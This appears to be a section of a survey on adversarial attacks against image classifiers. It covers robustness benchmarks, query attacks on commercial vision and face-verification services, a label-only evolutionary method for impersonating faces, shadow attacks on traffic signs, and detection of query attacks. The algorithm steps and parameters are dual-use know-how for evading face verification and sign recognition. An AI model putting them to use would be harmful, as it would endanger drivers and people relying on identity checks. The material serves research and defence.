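Researchers used to choose their own attacks to test their defences, and often chose weak ones. AutoAttack replaced this with a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three of them use gradients, and the fourth is the Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to fool the model with, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

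The Square Attack is included as a safeguard against gradient masking because it doesn't use gradients. If it fools the model on many images that survived the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading. If it succeeds on only a few, the result is mildly reassuring, but a defence can also cause this by flattening the model's scores or by being hard to attack with random squares.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They also invite attacks tailored to particular defences, especially where AutoAttack warns that its result may be too high. The project's documentation, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, gives a small example of why several attacks are better than one. A network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. An ordinary PGD attack reduced that to 29, the first of AutoAttack's gradient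 attacks reduced it to 27, and the next made the network misclassify one more.

The leaderboard accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop. These rules exclude the main causes of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified, and therefore most of the defences in GenAttack's tests. Reduced bit depth and JPEG compression, in their usual forms, are excluded because they use rounding, which gives zero gradients. Total variance minimization is excluded because it uses randomness and an optimization loop. A binary network with hard thresholds would also fail the gradient rule.

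*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound of 8/255, it ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists MeanSparse at 73.10%, behind a network by Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks Bartoldson's network first. A tailored attack on MeanSparse would explain the difference, since the leaderboard is meant to show the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. If both figures for MeanSparse are valid, the lower one is the better estimate, because each is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

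The best upper limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 has thus risen from 47% for the network that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018 to about 74%, at almost the same perturbation bound. Bunzel gives lower top figures for harder tasks, with 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is for a perturbation bound of only 4/255, less than a third of the 0.05 that GenAttack used.

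Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. The 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than standard models with the same architecture. Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy under other kinds of disturbance. It helps on average with common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and noise, but in an example on Ecosyste.ms with heavy fog, a standard network classified 74.4% of images correctly and three robust ones between 22.0% and 38.8%.

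## Attacks on commercial services and in the physical world

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers ran the target network themselves and could send it any number of images. A commercial service, however, may return only a few labels, alter each image before classifying it, and charge for queries or limit them. Its owner can also replace the model at any time.

### What a live service changes

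Missing scores hinder a population search the most. If the attacker's target label is missing from the service's short list for every candidate, all candidates have the same fitness, and selection is random until a mutation happens to bring the target onto the list.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the cost of missing scores by running targeted NES attacks on Inception-v3 with a perturbation bound of 0.05.

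| What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2,700,000 |

In the two restricted settings, the attack starts from a photograph of the target class, so the target label is visible from the start. It then alternates between moving the image closer to the original and raising the target's score. When there is no score, the attack estimates a substitute by measuring how reliably the image keeps the target label when small random noise is added. Each estimate takes 50 queries, which accounts for most of the 54-fold increase between the last two rows.

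Google Cloud Vision, a general image-labelling service, returns "confidence scores" that do not add up to 1. This does not affect tournament selection or a particle swarm, which only rank the candidates, but an attacker using GenAttack would have to adjust its temperature. Rounded scores do more harm than an unfamiliar scale because they create ties.

Unknown preprocessing weakens fine noise. If a service halves the width and height of an image by averaging blocks of four pixels, independent random changes shrink to about half their size. Averaging doesn't weaken a change that all four pixels share, so coarse noise and squares have an advantage. The attacker doesn't need to know about the resizing, because every query passes through it.

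Query limits rule out some attacks. In 2016, the face-recognition service Face++ allowed each user 50,000 free queries a month. That would cover four median GenAttack runs on ImageNet, but the median label-only attack in the table would take 54 months. A limit on queries per second also removes the benefit of sending a whole generation at once.

A model update during an attack causes trouble for algorithms that rely on old query results. A particle swarm stores its best positions and their scores for the whole run, so after an update it may keep pulling its particles towards a point that no longer works. NES discards its samples after each step, so it recovers quickly. An attacker can reduce the problem by periodically querying the stored best points again. A finished adversarial example may also stop working when the owner updates the model.

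### Tests on live services, 2016 to 2019

| Year | Service | Search method | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Face++, face recognition | Particle swarm | 4 pairs of people, 3 runs each | All runs succeeded, with averages of 25 to 134 queries per pair |
| 2018 | Google Cloud Vision | NES | 1 photograph | Succeeded at a bound of 0.1; no query count |
| 2018 | Clarifai, food recognition | NES | 1 grey image | Succeeded after about 5,000 queries |
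| 2018 | Baidu, animal recognition | NES | 1 grey image | Target label in first place after about 3,900 queries |
| 2019 | Tencent, face verification | Label-only evolution strategy | 10 pairs of faces | Average change of about 0.05 after up to 10,000 queries |

Each particle in the Face++ attack was a pair of coloured glasses drawn onto a photograph of one person to make the service recognize someone else, the target. Face++ returned only its three most likely names. If the target was not among them, the swarm was first optimized towards a person who was, to try to bring the target into the top three. The attack needed very few queries, but the researchers had trained the service to recognize only ten people. For one pair of people, the average was 25 queries, the same as the size of the swarm, so the first random glasses were probably enough. The researchers added the glasses digitally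 and did not test printed ones against Face++.

For the Google test, Ilyas and colleagues chose a photograph of skiers and the label "dog", which the service had not listed for it. Their attack started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looked like the skiers but was labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The service still listed "snow" at 84%. The limit on how much the image could differ from the skiers photograph was twice the one in their laboratory tests. Guo and colleagues later tried SimBA on the same service.

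Du, Fang and colleagues reported the Clarifai and Baidu tests in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018). They did not require the result to resemble a given photograph, so they produced fooling images rather than adversarial examples in the usual sense. Their attack starts from a plain grey image and uses NES to change one small tile, which it repeats across the picture. On Inception-v3, with all probabilities visible and 64-by-64-pixel tiles, it reached each of 1,000 target labels in an average of 1,701 queries. In a single test where they could see only the top 20 labels, it took 10,820 queries.

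In their attacks on live services, Du and colleagues chose target labels that the services already returned. Clarifai labelled the grey image "vegetable", and the target, "apple", was 13th on its list. Baidu labelled the image "non-animal". Du and colleagues used 1,500 queries to push that label out of the top five, then picked "purple heron" from the labels that remained. Another 2,400 queries put "purple heron" in first place with a score of only 0.042, and 3,000 more raised the score to 0.243. The attack would probably have been harder if it had needed one particular label from the start.

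### Evolving a face with labels only

The Tencent test used an attack by Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. It needs only a yes or no from a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. To impersonate someone, the attacker starts with that person's photograph, which the system accepts, and gradually turns it into a photograph of somebody else without losing the "yes". The method is a version of CMA-ES with one parent and one child per generation:

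1. Draw random noise z on a coarse grid of 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 values. Each value has its own variance, cᵢ, which sets how widely it varies.
2. Keep a twentieth of the values and set the rest to zero. Values with a larger cᵢ are more likely to be kept.
3. Enlarge the noise to full size and add a small step towards the original image.
4. Keep the new image if it is closer to the original and the system still says "yes".
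5. After a success, increase the variance of the values that changed most in recent successes.

For the last step, the attack keeps a running average p of successful moves, as ordinary CMA-ES does, and updates

p ← 0.99·p + 0.14·z/σ

cᵢ ← 0.999·cᵢ + 0.001·pᵢ²,

where σ is the overall width of the noise. This is the diagonal form of CMA-ES.

The attack needs the step towards the original image because random noise alone nearly always increases the distance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such noise is almost perpendicular to the direction of the original. If the noise is a tenth as long as the current distance, the new distance is √(1 + 0.1²) = 1.005 times the old one. With a 2% step towards the original, it becomes √(0.98² + 0.1²) = 0.985 times the old one. The attack lengthens the step towards the original when more than a fifth of recent attempts succeed and shortens it when fewer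 do.

Dong and colleagues first tested the evolutionary attack on three face-recognition networks. In impersonations against one of them, ArcFace, its average squared error after 5,000 queries was equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.011, compared with 0.096 for the Boundary Attack. By 100,000 queries the two had nearly converged, at 0.0035 and 0.0041, so the evolutionary attack mainly saves queries early on.

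Learning the variances contributed little to this by itself. In impersonation tests on ArcFace that apparently used the full pixel space, it reduced the squared error by 4%, or by 35% when the variances also determined which values to change. The complete attack, which also used the coarse grid, reduced the remaining error by more than three quarters.

The perturbations on Tencent's service were about eight times as large as those on ArcFace with the same budget, and the paper does not explain the difference. One possible reason is the decision rule Dong and colleagues chose, which counted a similarity score above 90 as a match. They used the score only for this yes-or-no test, so an attack that used its exact value might have done better. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were two and a half times as large again, and the label-only version of NES found no adversarial image within 10,000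 queries.

Researchers have since continued to develop evolutionary attacks that use only the model's output label. A 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues, a different group with the same surname, describes two of them. SparseEvo evolves a mask that selects which pixels to change, and tries to select as few as possible. EvoIBA applies a diagonal form of CMA-ES near the boundary between two labels to reduce the L2 distance. The survey also notes that some deployed systems return generated text. An attacker would have to build a fitness function from the wording of that text, much as GATAS built one from speech transcripts.

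None of the five tests in the table shows how the same services would respond today, and three of them are based on a single image. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested attacks directly on cloud services and found the attacks less effective than earlier research papers had suggested. Those papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The workshop paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency.

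### Shadows on traffic signs

An attacker who can't upload an image may still be able to change the scene in front of a camera. The change has to be large and simple, such as a sticker, a shadow or a patch of light, because a camera at a distance does not record faint changes to individual pixels. A few numbers can describe such a change, so the search space is small enough for a modest swarm to explore.

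Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, used a particle swarm to search for triangular shadows that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. Each particle is a list of six coordinates, two for each corner of the triangle. To simulate the shadow, they multiplied the lightness of the pixels inside the triangle by a factor k and left the colours unchanged. In photographs of real shadows, the average k was 0.43.

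They first tried ZOO, but its estimated gradients exploded or vanished. The triangle's coordinates are whole numbers, and a pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it, so moving a corner slightly may change nothing or suddenly darken a pixel. The particle swarm only had to compare the classifier's confidence in the correct label for different triangles. If it failed, they restarted it up to four times.

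The targets were two small networks, one trained on 16 classes of US signs and the other on 43 classes of German signs. Both were at least 99% accurate on unaltered images. The attacks were untargeted, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Shadow factor k | US signs: success, queries | German signs: success, queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (dark) | 100%, 27 | 97.4%, 98 |
| 0.43 (average) | 98.2%, 91 | 90.5%, 127 |
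| 0.70 (faint) | 72.7%, 293 | 66.7%, 343 |

These counts are so low that it is unclear how much the swarm contributed. Random triangles may often have been enough for the darkest shadows, but Zhong and colleagues do not compare the swarm with them. Shapes with nine edges raised success on the German signs from 91% to 98%, but they look less natural and are harder to cast.

A real shadow also has to work from different distances and angles. For the physical tests, Zhong and colleagues therefore averaged each triangle's score over the original image and ten altered versions, with random changes in sharpness, brightness, perspective, motion blur and k, which took 11 queries per triangle. Once the swarm had found a triangle that produced a wrong label, they ran it again to make the classifier return that label as consistently as possible.

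Outdoors, Zhong and colleagues used a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow onto a US "speed limit 25" sign and filmed it while approaching. The classifier got all 220 frames wrong and read 96% of them as "speed limit 35". In a dark stairwell, with a flashlight in place of the sun, the classifier misread between 95% and 100% of the frames for four signs. Frames from one video are nearly identical, so these percentages are less conclusive than they sound, and the outdoor result amounts to one success with one sign. The researchers also drew the box around the sign by hand in each outdoor frame, so the test skipped the step in which a car has to find the sign.

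The sun's movement also limits how long the attack works. In a simulation with eight German signs and a fixed piece of cardboard, the shadow fooled the classifier for dozens of seconds to several minutes around the chosen time. Zhong and colleagues present this as an advantage, since an attacker could schedule the error for rush hour. The method needs a single strong light source and can't be used to produce a particular wrong label.

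Retraining both networks with a random shadow on every training image weakened the attack considerably, though most attempts still succeeded. The success rate dropped from 98% to 59% on US signs and from 90% to 74% on German ones, and successful attacks took about four to nine times as many queries. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### From research networks to real cars

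Later attacks also used particle swarms, but with different physical perturbations. *RFLA* (2023) uses reflected light, described by eight basic numbers for position, size, transparency, colour and angle, with one or two more for shapes such as triangles and hexagons. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) places fluorescent material on signs and, like Zhong and colleagues, uses a swarm because the coordinates are discrete. *Thermal Topology Collapse* scores its infrared patches on transformed images so that they still work when conditions change. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extended the shadow attack to real signs in Google Street View. It notes that the original method is inconvenient in practice because the attacker has to mark the region of the sign separately for every image.

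*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed, altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) ran what it describes as the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial systems. Some existing attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but this success did not carry over to others, and overall success was much lower than expected.

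One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. Suppose a system stores a sign after one correct reading, and an attack hides the sign in 95% of frames. If the frames were independent, the attack would have only a 36% chance of hiding it in all of 20 frames. Storing signs would also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. A fake that works in 10% of frames would have an 88% chance of registering at least once in 20 frames. The share of misread frames, which Zhong and colleagues report, is therefore a poor guide to what a car would do.

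### Detecting an attack from its queries

A service can also look for the attack itself. Query attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to detect attacks.

Blacklight computes a fingerprint for each incoming image. This is a set of hashes, short codes computed from samples of the image, and two nearly identical images share many of them. If each fingerprint has ten hashes and the alarm threshold is five, an image that shares eight hashes with an earlier query is flagged, and an unrelated photograph that shares one passes. The hashes are one-way, so an attacker can't work backwards from them to design an image that avoids a match. Looking up matching hashes is fast even among millions of stored queries, and the service can clear its records every day or two.

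Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks, including two versions of NES and the Boundary Attack. It detected all of them, usually after two to six queries. The Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of another class, took longer to detect, but still fewer than 40 queries on average. For the other attacks, Blacklight flagged more than 90% of all queries.

Li and colleagues assume that attackers have many accounts and will switch to a new one after a ban, so flagging most of the queries matters more than flagging the first one quickly. When the service rejected every flagged query, the attacks' success rate fell to zero. Against an earlier detector, which flagged fewer than 2% of the queries, persistent attackers still succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time.

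The tests did not include GenAttack, but it should be easy to detect in the same way. All its candidates stay within ε of one original image, so no two differ by more than 2ε at any pixel, and the first generation alone contains six near-copies. A rejected query also returns no fitness value, so the algorithm cannot rank that candidate for selection.

Li and colleagues report that Blacklight withstood several countermeasures, but adaptive attackers have defeated many detectors of this kind. The approach also depends on ordinary queries being dissimilar. A car's camera produces a stream of nearly identical frames, so the same test would constantly raise false alarms.

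### Would a real attacker bother?

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from their tests that machine-learning systems remain vulnerable even when attackers have few queries and little information. Attacks can also require little skill, since Guo and colleagues' SimBA takes fewer than 20 lines of code. On this view, query attacks are a practical threat to any classifier the public can query.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that abundant real-world evidence shows that attackers use simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems. Several of them worked at companies that face such attacks, including Meta and Norton. Their material includes 100 phishing pages designed to evade detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection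 Systems* (2023) reports that they failed to identify any attacker who computes gradients to craft real attacks.

An attacker with many images to send has little reason to use thousands of queries perfecting one. If a crude change, made without any queries, gets a banned image past a filter 2% of the time, a spammer who sends 5,000 altered images gets about 100 through. Du and colleagues used about as many queries to produce one image that Clarifai labelled "apple". Surrogate attacks can also avoid queries. Ilyas and colleagues cite one on Clarifai that used none while building its images, 18% of which received the chosen label. A researcher would consider that rate poor, but it is good enough for someone sending thousands of images.

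Attackers can't query some systems at all. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detection systems are not designed to answer outsiders, and that the features they examine constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. It considers simple blind changes the most practical attack.

But genetic algorithms and particle swarms don't compute gradients either, so the slogan about gradients proves less about evolutionary attacks than it seems to. A spammer who sends several versions of a message, sees which one arrives and varies that one is already searching by mutation and selection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but suggests that an attacker without them could try random changes and keep the best.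 Simple tactics are therefore closer to an evolutionary attack than to a gradient attack, and an attacker might move to an evolutionary attack if crude changes stopped working.

The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues is also strongest for spam, phishing and similar abuse, where any success helps the attacker. Crude changes are much less useful to someone who has to pass as a particular person, or whose image has to look unaltered to a human reviewer. Face verification is the clearest example, and an attacker there might find thousands of queries worthwhile. However, the Tencent test assumed that the attacker could upload an altered file. If the system takes its own photograph, the attacker needs a physical object that works under real lighting, and the results on commercial cars suggest that making one is considerably harder than fooling a network in a laboratory.
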